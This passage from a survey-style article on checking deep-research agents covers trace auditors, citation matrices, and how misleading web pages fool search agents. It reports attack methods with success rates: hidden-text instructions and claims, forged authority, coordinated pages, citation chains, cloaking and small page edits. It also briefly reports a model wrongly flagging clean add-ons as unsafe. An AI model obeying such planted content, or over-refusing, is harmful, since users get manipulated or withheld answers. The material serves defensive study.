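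| Model | Plain prompt | Codex | Claude Code | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 / 10.3 | 12.1 / 6.4 | 20.2 / 9.9 | 50.5 / 23.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 / 14.9 | 34.5 / 15.6 | 37.7 / 17.5 | 52.5 / 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 / 11.3 | 24.3 / 11.9 | 29.8 / 14.9 | 54.9 / 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 / 15.7 | 35.0 / 15.7 | 29.0 / 14.2 | 48.4 / 19.9 |

DRIFT's F1 is 13 to 28 points above the next best method for every model. The coding agents are sometimes worse than the plain prompt, so the gain doesn't come merely from giving the model more steps. When the researchers added DRIFT's stages one at a time, the claim ledger brought the largest improvement. In a separate comparison of Qwen models, larger ones were not consistently better at this task.

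First-error accuracy improved much less than F1. According to the paper's abstract, both measures improved by up to 30 points, but the results support this only for F1. First-error accuracy rose by 4 to 13 points over the plain prompt, and even DRIFT correctly identified the first error in fewer than one run in four. On the hard cases it did so in 7% to 12% of runs, and with GPT-5.4 it only tied with Claude Code. The labels may explain some of the low accuracy, since human readers also disagree about where a run first went wrong. Low accuracy on this measure matters most to someone who wants to restart the agent just before the mistake.

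On hard cases, 64% to 69% of the spans that DRIFT marked were real errors, but it found only 31% to 41% of the errors. The spans it marks are therefore worth checking, but the lack of a mark is only weak evidence that a span is correct.

DRIFT's token use is moderate. With three of the models, it used about 18,000 to 23,000 tokens per run, fewer than Claude Code and 1.6 to 3.2 times as many as the plain prompt. With Gemini, it used 53,000, mostly for the model's thinking.

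The auditors had little text to read. The plain prompt, which contains the entire run, averages only 5,600 to 14,200 tokens, depending on the model. That is at most about 1,200 tokens per span, so the spans can hardly include the full text of the pages that the agent opened. DRIFT was therefore tested on fairly condensed traces, and it might do worse if it had to find the decisive sentence in a dozen long pages.

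### Checking citations with two matrices

A ledger of five claims suits a question with one answer, but a long report needs a check on every sentence. In *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), reports from GPT-5's research mode averaged 142 statements. *DeepTRACE* splits an answer into statements, downloads the listed sources, and fills in two matrices with a row for each statement and a column for each source. A cell in the citation matrix $C$ is 1 if the statement cites the source. A cell in the factual-support matrix $F$ is 1 if a language model judges that the source supports the statement.

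Here is an invented report on the plant, with both matrices in one table:

| Statement | Trade blog | Company report | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building began in 2014. | Cited | Supports | |
| Production began in 2016. | | Cited, supports | Supports |
| The plant employs 400 people. | | Supports | Cited, supports |
| It is the company's largest plant. | Cited | | |

Citation accuracy is the share of citations that point to a source that supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the share of all supporting pairs that the report cites:

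$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum C \odot F}{\sum C}, \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C \odot F}{\sum F},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices cell by cell. Two of the four citations are good, so accuracy is 50%. There are five supporting pairs and the report cites two of them, so thoroughness is 40%. The last statement has no support in any column, which makes the rate of unsupported statements 25%. DeepTRACE leaves statements without relevant content, such as greetings, out of that last measure.

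Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems. These are the results for the five research modes in August 2025, so they describe products that are now more than a year old:

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| You.com Deep Research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
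| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |

You.com had the second-best citation accuracy, even though three quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. Statements without citations cannot lower citation accuracy, and a verifier that checks only citations will miss them.

An answer can also cite a good source for every sentence and still present only one side of a debate. On debate questions, between 55% and 95% of the answers from these systems were one-sided.

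The support matrix is only as reliable as the model that fills it in. On 100 checks, the model's judgements correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators, which the researchers call moderate, and the study relied on about 80,000 such judgements. Errors in these judgements can't explain the gap between 12.5% and 97.5%, but they do mean that a difference of a few points between two systems tells us little. About 15% of the sources also failed to download and were left out of the calculation. Any statement that depended on them would count as unsupported, so the true rates of unsupported statements may be somewhat lower.

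A verifier with the saved pages from the trace would avoid that last problem, and it could also check pages that the answer doesn't list as sources. When a cited page does not support a claim, Zhan and colleagues' checker searches everything else the agent retrieved. If it finds support there, the claim is misattributed. Otherwise, the claim is fabricated. In the invented report, "building began in 2014" is misattributed and needs a different citation, while "the company's largest plant" is fabricated and should be removed. In the six research agents that Zhan and colleagues tested, 7% to 21% of claims were misattributed and 10% to 15% were fabricated.

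### Evidence the agent retrieved and ignored

Neither matrix would help with the original plant answer. That answer makes one statement and cites one source, the blog, so each matrix has a single cell. The company's report has no column because the agent never listed it. To find evidence the agent saw but left out, the verifier has to start from the tool responses and work towards the answer.

DeepHalluBench, the benchmark that Zhan and colleagues built, includes a score for this fault. They divide every retrieved document into passages of 15 sentences, group passages on the same topic into clusters, and rank the clusters by relevance to the parts of the question. A cluster counts as used if at least one of its passages supports a claim that the agent made. Each ignored cluster $c$ receives a penalty,

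$$\mathcal{P}_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c},$$

where $S_c$ is its number of passages, $R_c$ its rank (1 for the most relevant) and $N_c$ the number of less relevant clusters that the agent did use. The total, divided by an estimate of the worst possible total, gives a score between 0 and 1.

If there are four clusters of equal size and the agent ignores one, the score is 1 when it ignores the most relevant cluster, 0.33 for the second most relevant, 0.11 for the third, and 0 for the least relevant. Leaving out material is penalized only if the agent used something less relevant in its place.

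On 100 questions chosen because they tend to cause such failures, the six agents scored between 0.10 and 0.48, where lower is better. Salesforce's open-source agent scored best, probably because it retrieved less and so had less to ignore. But it failed all 25 answerable questions that had a single correct answer, so a low score doesn't show that an agent is good at research.

The agents drew mostly on what they found early in a run, even when later material was more relevant. They also favored information that several sources repeated. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, they ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. A single company report that contradicts several blogs would form a small cluster, and if it turned up late, both tendencies would make an agent more likely to ignore it. A verifier could reasonably give extra attention to late results and to facts that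 only one source mentions.

Those percentages also mean that the agents ignored most of the highly relevant material. Any agent that retrieves hundreds of passages must do the same, so we can use the score to compare agents but not to show that a particular answer is wrong.

It can also overlook the fault in the plant run. The snippet from the company's report gives both dates, and the agent used it at step 4 as a second source for 2014, so the snippet may count as used even though the agent ignored the date that mattered. DRIFT's "conflicting" status suits a case like this better because it compares one claim with the wording of one source.

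Zhan and colleagues used their two annotators' judgement to check the parts of their method that had no standard test. In the first round, the annotators found discrepancies in 71% of the items they reviewed, and this fell to 4% after two rounds of changes to the prompts. The researchers appear to have used the same 20 runs throughout, in which case the rate would probably be higher than 4% on new runs.

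### When the page itself is wrong

All these methods accept the retrieved text without checking it. In the instructions for their claim checker, Zhan and colleagues call the retrieved passage the "Source of Truth", and they leave the search engine out of the audit. Wang and colleagues included a run in TELBench only if its errors could be verified from evidence in the trace. That rule is fair for a test of trace reading, but it means DRIFT's scores don't cover any other kind of error.

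One of their cases falls near the boundary between errors that are visible in the trace and errors that only the correct answer reveals. An agent had to identify the fruits in a painting by Janet Fish. It found a transcript that mentioned watermelon, pears and lemons, and later declared that the painting had no bananas. An auditor can see from the trace that the agent treated a partial description as complete. The experts had the correct answer, so they also knew that the painting did have bananas. In the published excerpts, bananas appear only in the agent's own queries, so an auditor without the answer could call the claim poorly supported but could hardly establish that it was false.

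If the blog in the plant run instead read "the company's first foreign plant began production in 2014", and the search at step 3 found nothing, the ledger entry would stay the same but the support status would become "direct". DRIFT sends only weak, missing and conflicting claims to its specialists, so they would not examine this one, and the tracer would mark no errors. Citation accuracy would be 100%, and the agent would have ignored nothing. The answer would still be wrong, because the agent correctly read a blog that was wrong. The same would happen with a page that was accurate about a different plant, if nothing in its text revealed this.

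A more capable model would not fix this, since "direct" is the correct status by DRIFT's definition. A verifier can at least avoid presenting that status as proof that the claim is true. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, uses an auditor that judges separately whether the trace supports each claim ("grounded" or "ungrounded") and whether the claim is true ("verified", "unverified" or "refuted"). The altered plant answer would be "grounded". An auditor with only the trace should also mark it "unverified", and would need evidence from outside the trace to mark it "refuted".

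## Misleading sources and what a trace shows of them

A misleading source here means any page that leads a reader to a wrong answer, either because it is false or because it is accurate but answers a different question. The altered plant blog, for example, gives the wrong year for the start of production. Some misleading pages leave no mark in the trace.

It helps a verifier to sort these pages by how they affect the evidence. A low-quality page, or one with forged authority, adds a false statement, sometimes under an impressive name. Several pages that only seem independent, or a chain of pages citing one another, make one statement look like several. When a snippet differs from its page, a page contains text hidden from human readers, or a site shows agents different text, the agent receives something that a person checking the citation would not find. A true page that answers a different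 question adds only correct statements, so the error comes from how the agent uses them.

### Low-quality pages

Ordinary searches can return unreliable pages even when no one has planted them. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write a plausible query for each of 1,000 fictional people and collected up to ten Google results per query. Of the 8,933 sites, GPT-4.1 flagged 380 (4.3%) as probable content farms, which publish shallow articles mainly to attract search traffic. This figure is a rough estimate because a model, rather than people, judged the sites. If such sites are spread randomly across the results, about one query in three returns at least one.

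The researchers also had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer 1,000 yes/no health questions with and without search. Its answer changed in 46 cases. They read these cases and found that in most of them the model had become more willing to accept risky treatments, often after retrieving sources such as personal blogs.

The main experiment used 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful output, prompt injection (instructions in a page that the agent obeys) and misinformation. Each case paired a harmless question with one unreliable page written by a model. The researchers added this page after the five real results from the agent's first search, and counted a failure if the final answer showed the intended harm. They tested 17 models in up to three kinds of agent.

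GPT-4.1-mini had the worst result, failing in 90.5% of runs in an agent that searches once and then answers. It failed in 77.8% when it could choose to search up to three times, and in 57.4% in a deep research design that plans, searches and reflects. The safest combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with up to three searches, still failed in 4.6%. Of the risks tested, misinformation caused failures most often on average. The models date from 2025, and the rates apply to pages already known to mislead, since the researchers kept a case only if its page had misled a baseline agent. For misinformation, that left 60 of 318 candidates.

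The trace shows how many searches the agent made after it encountered the misleading page, which appears to affect how often it fails. When the researchers forced GPT-4.1-mini to use all its searches, failures fell from 49.9% with three searches to 36.7% with nine. When it could stop early, the failure rate stayed near 74% regardless of the limit. A verifier could therefore treat stopping right after one weak source as a warning sign.

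The text of the page also gives some warning. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini screen the search results for unreliable pages before the agent read them. This filter caught 44.2% of the planted pages and roughly halved the failures. Most of the pages it caught were easy to recognise because the test did not require stealth, so it would probably catch fewer pages written by a careful author. Reminding the agent that some sites are unreliable did little. The same model could often spot a bad source when that was its only task, but failed to act on this while answering a question.

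A verifier that sees only the answer has less evidence. For agents with up to three searches, a model rated the answers slightly more helpful with the misleading page than without it (92.2 against 91.4 out of 100).

### Comparing the kinds

SafeSearch sorts its cases by the harm that results, so it can't show which kind of page works best. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares the kinds directly with a test called SearchGEO. Its 44 questions ask for a recommendation in health, finance, law or consumer technology. Thirteen models answered each question once with clean results and once under each of six kinds of manipulation, which makes 308 cases per model. The planted pages promoted an invented product or service, and an attack counted as successful if the final answer recommended it, even with caveats.

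Over the 264 manipulated cases, the manipulation's success rate averaged 13.4%, ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. No model recommended an invented product in any of the 572 clean runs.

| Kind of manipulation | Planted results | Average success, 13 models | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text that gives the agent an instruction | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
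| Hidden text that makes a factual claim | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Snippet that differs from its page | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Pages that only seem independent | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Chain of pages citing one another | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The last two kinds had three planted results instead of one, which accounts for some of their lead. On Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues found success rates of 39%, 55% and 77% with one, two and three distinct agreeing sources. Repeating the same institutional page up to three times made almost no difference, nor did changing the position of the planted pages in the results. The comparison is imperfect because the repeated page relied on forged authority, while the distinct sources were a mixture of types. These results also come from only one model, the most vulnerable of the thirteen.

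An unsuccessful attack can still affect the answer. In 15.0% of the cases where a citation chain failed, the answer was noticeably closer to the attacker's claim than the answer from the clean run. A verifier that only looks for the planted product's name in the answer would miss this shift.

The robust models did not search more than the others. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches per case and was fooled in 0.8% of attacks, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches and was fooled in 9.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models rely more on what they learned in training. That helps against an invented brand, but it may not help when the answer to a question is newer than the training data.

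Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated, but the same suspicion can produce false alarms. In a separate test with ten clean questions about add-ons for an agent program called OpenClaw, the model wrongly treated the program or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight. GPT-5.4-mini raised no false alarms on these questions, but it recommended a fabricated add-on in all ten cases when the planted pages were present.

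### Forged and borrowed authority

A page with forged authority appears to come from an institution, an expert or a journal. The trace records the address, the title and the credentials that the page displays. All of these come from the page's author, so a verifier that reads only the trace sees the same convincing source that the agent saw.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models weigh a piece of evidence differently depending on its claimed origin, even when nothing in the transcript authenticates that origin. The agent's design can make this worse. Under the default OpenClaw setup, the success rate of forged authority rose from 27.3% to 59.1% on Gemini 3 Flash, although it fell on the two other models tested.

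To check such a page, the verifier has to use other sources to find out whether the institution exists and whether its own site lists the study. SearchGEO's institutions are all fictional, so searches for them should find nothing. A search for a real institution's minor report might also find nothing, so an empty result would justify a verdict of "unverified" but not "false".

Checking the publisher fails when someone has altered one page on a real site. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 34 studies, describes an experiment called WARP that changed about 13 words on a single page of user-written content, such as a forum thread. Three open research agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of simulated runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports. Such an edit would not change the site's reputation score. An earlier copy of the page might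 reveal the edit, but a normal trace doesn't include one.

### Several pages with one origin

Suppose the agent in the plant run finds three trade sites that all give 2014 as the start of production. If three people looked into the date separately, that is strong evidence. If two of the sites copied the third, it is no better than one page. Suppose further that a site is three times as likely to print 2014 when the date is right as when it is wrong. The odds that 2014 is right are then

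$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before} \times 3^{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of independent origins, not the number of pages. Starting from even odds, three independent sites raise the probability to 96%. Three sites with one origin raise it only to 75%. In a simulation in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a reader that assumed independence became more and more overconfident as reports from a single origin multiplied, while a reader that allowed for the shared origin stayed well calibrated.

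Only some models seem to make this mistake. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave four models claims backed by one or more reports. Two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and phi4, accepted far more false claims when the number of reports and outlets rose from one to three. They also ignored a note explaining that the copies shared one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro took such information into account, whether it came in a note or a table. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which reviews similar experiments, also notes that the results vary with the model and the setting.

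In that test, the experimenters supplied the information about origins, but a verifier has to infer it from the trace. Clues include a distinctive phrase or odd figure that appears on several pages, or a shared reference to one press release. A shared mistake is stronger evidence of a common origin than a shared correct fact, because two careful writers seldom make the same mistake independently. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes earlier work on combining web sources that uses this idea to detect copying and give copied evidence less weight. Copying is hard to detect when a trace contains only a dozen pages, and harder when coordinated pages vary in wording. A verifier can sometimes show that two pages are connected but can rarely rule out a connection.

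Chains are easier to see because the pages refer to each other. If a review cites a study and a forum post cites both, the verifier can follow the references back and count all three pages as a single origin. It needs the full text of the pages, since a snippet seldom includes the references. In SearchGEO, which had no such check, chains were the most successful manipulation, and on all ten models outside the Gemini family they were at least as successful as pages that merely agreed.

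Telling an agent to cross-check its sources does not reliably protect it from misleading ones. Chen and colleagues gave three models a prompt that required two or three independent sources for a claim. The success rate of citation chains fell from 45.5% to 25.0% on MiniMax-M2.7 and from 61.4% to 45.5% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but rose from 65.9% to 68.2% on Gemini 3 Flash. Luo and colleagues report a similar problem from another study, HAE-GEO, in which ten agents became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when the planted pages supported one another. Defensive prompts made those agents check more but seldom made them give up a claim they had already accepted.

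### Text that a person would not find

At step 3 of the plant run, the agent read a snippet of the company's report but never opened the report itself. If the snippet had contained a date that isn't in the report, the trace would show only the snippet. A verifier that also has the saved page can compare the snippet with it.

The 1.2% success rate in SearchGEO for snippets that differ from their pages probably understates the danger for an agent like this one. SearchGEO's search tool returned the page text with the snippet, so the models could check the snippet against the page, which never mentioned the product. An agent that answers from a list of snippets has no page text to check them against.

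A web page can contain hidden text, which a browser doesn't display but a text-extraction tool passes on to the agent. The verifier can read this text in the trace, but nothing marks it as hidden. Comparing the extracted text with the page as a browser displays it would reveal the hidden text. If the browsing tool returns only a summary, the summary may mix hidden claims with visible ones, and the verifier would need the original file to tell them apart.

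Models have become fairly good at ignoring hidden instructions, but a hidden factual claim doesn't look like an attack. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions succeeded in 2.3% of cases and hidden factual claims in 18.2%. The defensive prompt reduced the rate for factual claims to zero. A verifier that scans a trace only for commands would miss hidden factual claims, the more effective of the two attacks.

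Some sites send agents a different page from the one people see. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that websites already serve misleading content to suspected bots to prevent unauthorised copying. An honest research agent could therefore receive false text from a site whose owners have no stake in its question. It is unclear how often this happens to research agents, and none of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues surveyed examines it specifically.

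A trace can't show that a site gave the agent a different page from the one people see, because it contains only the agent's version. Someone who clicks on the citation sees the normal page and may conclude that the agent invented its quotation. A verifier that reopens the address with the same software might receive the same false text and confirm the claim. To detect the difference, the verifier would have to fetch the page as an ordinary browser does and compare it with the copy saved during the run. A mismatch still wouldn't prove that the site treats agents differently, since the page may have changed since the run.

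### True pages that answer a different question

In 2024, 123 new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong, compared with 108 in 2023. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent for the 2024 figure and put pages that accurately gave the 2023 figure among its search results. The agent, based on Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model trained for research, answered 108. They call this mistake lazy grounding, meaning that the agent relies on a real source that answers a related but different question.

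For each test question, the researchers had a model write a close variant with a different answer. The variant might change the date range, ask about a related person, or ask for another property of the same thing. A separate check accepted a variant only if it was unambiguous and its answer was correct for the variant but wrong for the original question. They then prepared ten search records per question that supported the variant's answer, and asked the agent the original question.

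For three of the benchmarks, the search tool combined these records with real Google results, ranked everything by similarity to the agent's query and returned the top ten. For the fourth, BrowseComp+, the records went into the benchmark's fixed document collection. None of the records were published on the web. The experiment covers three models on four benchmarks, or 12 pairs, with 100 questions per benchmark and three runs of each question with and without the added records.

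Each cell below shows accuracy without the added records, then accuracy with them. The figure in brackets is adoption, the share of runs in which the agent gave the variant's answer. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| xBench | 69.3 → 52.0 (27.0) | 65.0 → 52.7 (23.0) | 74.3 → 71.0 (7.7) |
| GAIA | 66.0 → 57.3 (17.7) | 59.0 → 53.3 (22.0) | 62.3 → 57.0 (10.7) |
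| BrowseComp+ | 27.0 → 19.3 (36.3) | 31.7 → 22.0 (29.0) | 43.0 → 52.3 (5.0) |
| HLE | 28.7 → 26.7 (17.7) | 30.7 → 24.3 (15.0) | 46.7 → 44.7 (13.7) |

Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average, with the largest drop, 17.3 points, for Tongyi on xBench. It fell in 11 of the 12 pairs, but with only 100 questions per pair, the 95% confidence interval excludes zero in just six of those 11. The evidence for adoption is more consistent, since adoption occurred in every pair.

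The adoption rate is often higher than the loss of accuracy because many of the runs that adopt the variant's answer would have failed anyway. On xBench, Tongyi adopted that answer in 20.7% of the cases it had answered correctly without the added records, and in 41.3% of the cases it had answered incorrectly. An agent with no good answer of its own seems more likely to take one that roughly fits. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports the related finding that models adopt a source's error more often when they already consider that wrong answer plausible.

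Gemini 3 Flash did better on BrowseComp+ with the added records because a neighbouring answer can be a useful clue. For one question, Gemini had to name the protagonist of a video game. It had failed to identify the game, *Venture*, on its own, but it found the name in the added records and then worked out that the protagonist was Winky. Opening one of these records is therefore not a fault in itself.

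Snippets from the added records appeared in all 100 xBench runs of each model, but Tongyi opened at least one of the records in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2. The researchers read the paired runs and found that Gemini more often kept track of the question's exact conditions. That may be why it opened so few of the records, or it may open fewer pages in general.

Detecting the mismatch didn't always prevent an error. In one case the question asked for a compound's catalogue number, and the added records gave its molecular weight, 325.8. Tongyi identified the figure in its reasoning as a probable molecular weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong catalogue number. This doesn't count as adoption, because the final answer matched neither the original nor the variant, but the page still caused the error. A verifier would find it only by following 325.8 through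 the queries.

In tests with Tongyi, Zhang and colleagues also varied the records. Adoption was 9% when the record appeared early in the run, 10% in the middle and 15% late, though with 100 runs each these differences could be chance. Adoption was 23% when records set out the answer in its own field and 19% when they used ordinary prose. When the ten records supported several different variants instead of one, adoption fell from 20.2% to 15.0% and accuracy rose from 49.5% to 73.0%. This fits the SearchGEO finding that agreement between pages is persuasive, although here the ten agreeing records were paraphrases of a single question.

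Three people checked a sample of 40 variants. They confirmed that every new answer was wrong for the original question, but confirmed only 34 as correct for the variant. Up to 15% of the added records may therefore have been ordinary misinformation, which is probably too little to explain the results.

### Why the usual checks accept these pages

The page passes a credibility check because a university's own statistics page is reliable, and it passes a fact check because 108 people did join in 2023. A citation check can also miss the problem, depending on how the agent phrased its claim. If the answer reads "108 new academic staff joined", the page supports it, because the answer omits the year, which appears only in the question.

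The verifier should therefore take the terms of the claim from the question and not from the agent's sentence. For the trade blog in the original plant run, the comparison looks like this:

| The question asks about | The blog gives | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| This company | This company | Same |
| Its first plant abroad | "First foreign plant" | Same |
| The start of production | The opening | Different event |
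| A year | 2014 | Right type of answer |

One mismatch is enough to stop the page from counting as direct support, though it doesn't establish that 2014 is wrong.

The cases in *Lazy Grounding* suggest which terms to compare between the question and a source. One agent rejected a five-digit county code because the question asked for a ZIP code. Another noticed that a page named the director of a television episode, but the question asked for the episode. A third distinguished an empress's two sons from her three children. Dates should be compared too. One added record counted the albums a singer released from 2001 to 2009, but the question covered 2000 to 2009, and the extra year changed the answer from 2 to 3.

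Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this check by instructing the agent, GPT-5 mini, to keep the question's constraints fixed and to identify exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it. On xBench, adoption fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, a reduction of 6.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.0). Accuracy with the added records rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so most of the runs that avoided the variant's answer must have ended in another wrong answer. Accuracy on clean searches didn't change. A separate verifier might do better because the comparison would be its only task, but this experiment didn't test one.

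Such a check can also be too strict. Pages often leave out a condition that is obvious from context, such as the year on a page of annual statistics. When a condition is missing rather than different, the verifier should look at the rest of the page before objecting. If the page is about another plant and its text doesn't show this, the comparison finds no mismatch and the verifier needs a new search.

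A trace is less useful when the question doesn't define its terms. Luo and colleagues compared several attacks in 3,520 simulated research runs. In one attack, a page introduced a made-up measure for comparing products, and the attacker's product became the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of the reports. Keeping the agent tied to the original question did not prevent this, perhaps because people who ask for the best product seldom list their criteria. A trace shows when a new criterion first appears and which page it came from. But good research also turns up new criteria, so the verifier would have to check whether anyone else uses the new one.

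### What to check for each kind

In the table below, M marks statements based on measurement and R marks statements based on reasoning. The measurements come from research agents and a page filter, not from a verifier that read finished traces.

| Kind of misleading source | Visible in the trace? | Check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality page | Partly: a filter caught 44.2% of planted unreliable pages from their text (M) | Judge the source separately from the answer (M); look for a better source (R) |
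| Forged authority | The claimed name is visible, but not whether it is genuine (R) | Look up the institution and the study elsewhere (R) |
| Pages that only seem independent | Only if they share wording, errors or a named origin (R) | Trace each page to its origin and count origins, not pages (R) |
| Chain of pages citing one another | Yes, if the log has the pages' full text (R) | Follow the references to the first source and count it once (R) |
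| Snippet that differs from its page | Only if the log also has the page (R) | Compare the snippet with the saved page (R) |
| Text hidden from human readers | The words are visible, but not that they were hidden (R) | Compare the extracted text with the displayed page (R) |
| Page that shows agents different text | No (R) | Fetch it as an ordinary browser and compare it with the saved copy (R) |
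| True page that answers a different question | The snippets appeared in all 100 runs examined per model (M); the mismatch shows if the text states its terms (R) | Compare the page with the question's exact terms: as an instruction to the agent, this cut adoption from 20.7% to 14.3% (M) |

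## Checking the answer with new searches

In the altered plant run, the trade blog gave 2014 as the start of production, and nothing in the trace contradicted it. A verifier with only the trace has to mark that claim as supported. If it runs its own search and opens the company's report, it finds that the date was 2016. However, new searches take time and money, and some answers are much harder to check than others.

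### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Solving a Sudoku takes many attempts, but anyone can check a completed grid against the rules in a minute. Researchers call this the asymmetry of verification. It doesn't hold for every task. Proving that a program has no security holes, for example, can be far harder than writing the program.

Many search questions, like the Sudoku, are harder to solve than to check. BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, includes a question about a video game from 1992. Two of the clues are that the first game in the series appeared in a famous record book and that the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. An agent may have to go through many series to find the right one, but once it has a title, a few searches are enough to check the release year and each clue.

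*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) reports how many search calls three models needed for each task. Each cell gives the average number of calls to propose an answer, then the average to check one. BrowseComp-zh is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and GAIA is a set of more general assistant tasks.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | GAIA |
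|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 / 11.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 | 9.7 / 7.9 |
| K2 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 6.2 / 5.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 / 18.0 | 48.3 / 9.0 | 17.4 / 10.6 |

Checking an answer takes the fewest calls relative to the original search when that search was long. On GAIA, K2 needed almost as many calls to check an answer as to propose one. On a fourth benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, the researchers considered checking and proposing about equally hard and didn't use a verifier.

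The table counts calls per proposed answer, right or wrong. GLM-4.5 got at most 27% of the BrowseComp questions right in a single run, so each right answer took several times as many calls as the table lists. The table also doesn't show how often the check reached the right verdict.

### Answers that are expensive to check

A long report has no single answer to test against a short list of clues. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that BrowseComp's kind of checking does not carry over to the long reports that commercial products deliver. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) write in *DeepFact* that checking one claim in such a report can take hours, and that a report may contain hundreds.

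Specialists at PhD level checked claims from reports in their own fields, with some claims whose answers were already known hidden among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so most of the mistakes were probably errors that the specialists missed. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence that a model had gathered. Some of that gain may come from returning to the same claims, but it suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding the evidence.

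Claims that something does not exist also take a lot of searching to check. A verifier can confirm from one page that a company has a plant in Brazil, but it will hardly ever find a page that proves the company has none. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, make the same point about searching a trace, where the verifier can't conclude anything from an empty result about text that the search didn't cover. A verifier can prove absence if it has a complete list. For example, it can establish that an agent never used a certain tool, because the log lists every call. To establish from the web that the company has no plant in Brazil, it would need something like an official register of the company's plants.

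Questions with "earliest" or "most" contain a hidden claim of this kind. Wan and colleagues give the example of an agent that relies on an incomplete secondary source to find a researcher's earliest publication. The plant question has the same problem, since it asks about the company's *first* plant abroad. A verifier that confirms 2016 as the start of production still hasn't ruled out an older plant. For these questions, properly accepting an answer takes much more work than rejecting it, which can be easy because one counterexample is enough.

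*PANINI-DR* (2026) describes a verifier that partly addresses this. It accepts a candidate answer only if the cited evidence both supports that answer and distinguishes it from plausible alternatives. For the plant question, the verifier would have to look into the company's other early plants, but it can compare only the alternatives that someone has thought of.

Even a well-specified question can have more than one good answer. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, and found 10 errors in the benchmark. Some official answers failed a condition of the question, and in other cases several answers met every condition.

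### How DeepVerifier chooses its questions

A verifier that checks everything ends up repeating the original research. DeepVerifier, whose trace summaries were described earlier, instead generates at most three questions about the weakest points of a run.

To learn where those weak points usually are, Wan and colleagues had two annotators compare failed runs with human-written solutions. The annotators recorded 555 mistakes, about 12 per failed run, which the researchers sorted into five classes and thirteen subclasses. The largest class was mistakes in finding sources, which included consulting the wrong evidence and relying on overly generic searches. The second largest was reasoning mistakes, which included premature conclusions, misreadings, and invented or overconfident claims. The other three were misunderstanding the task, faulty actions and running out of steps.

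Wang and colleagues found few retrieval errors, but the annotators for DeepVerifier also recorded evidence the agent should have consulted but didn't. An auditor of the trace can easily miss these omissions because no single step looks wrong.

After summarising the run, DeepVerifier lists suspicious behaviours and matches each with one error type. It then writes the fewest questions needed to check the answer. Each question names a source and has a yes or no answer. A separate agent answers the questions one at a time, and can search the web, take screenshots and run code to do so. A judge then reads the results, writes a short explanation and gives a score from 1 (entirely incorrect) to 4 (entirely correct). Wan and colleagues treated a score of 1 or 2 as a rejection in their experiments with repeated checks.

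For the original plant run, the output might look like this:

| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Suspicious behaviour | The agent relied on a trade blog and never opened the company's report |
| Possible error | Reliance on a secondary source |
| Source to consult | The company's report |
| Question | Does the report say that the plant began production in 2014? |
| Answer | No, it gives 2016 |
| Score | 1 |

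The agent that answers the question only has to open one document and look for one date, without working out which plant came first or finding a good source.

### What the searches contributed

Wan and colleagues tested DeepVerifier and two reduced versions of it on answers to GAIA questions that require web browsing. One reduced version could not search, and the other could search but received the whole task instead of a few narrow questions. The paper reports percentages, and the counts below are the whole numbers that fit them.

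| Version | Wrong answers caught, of 42 | Right answers rejected, of 48 | Precision | Recall |
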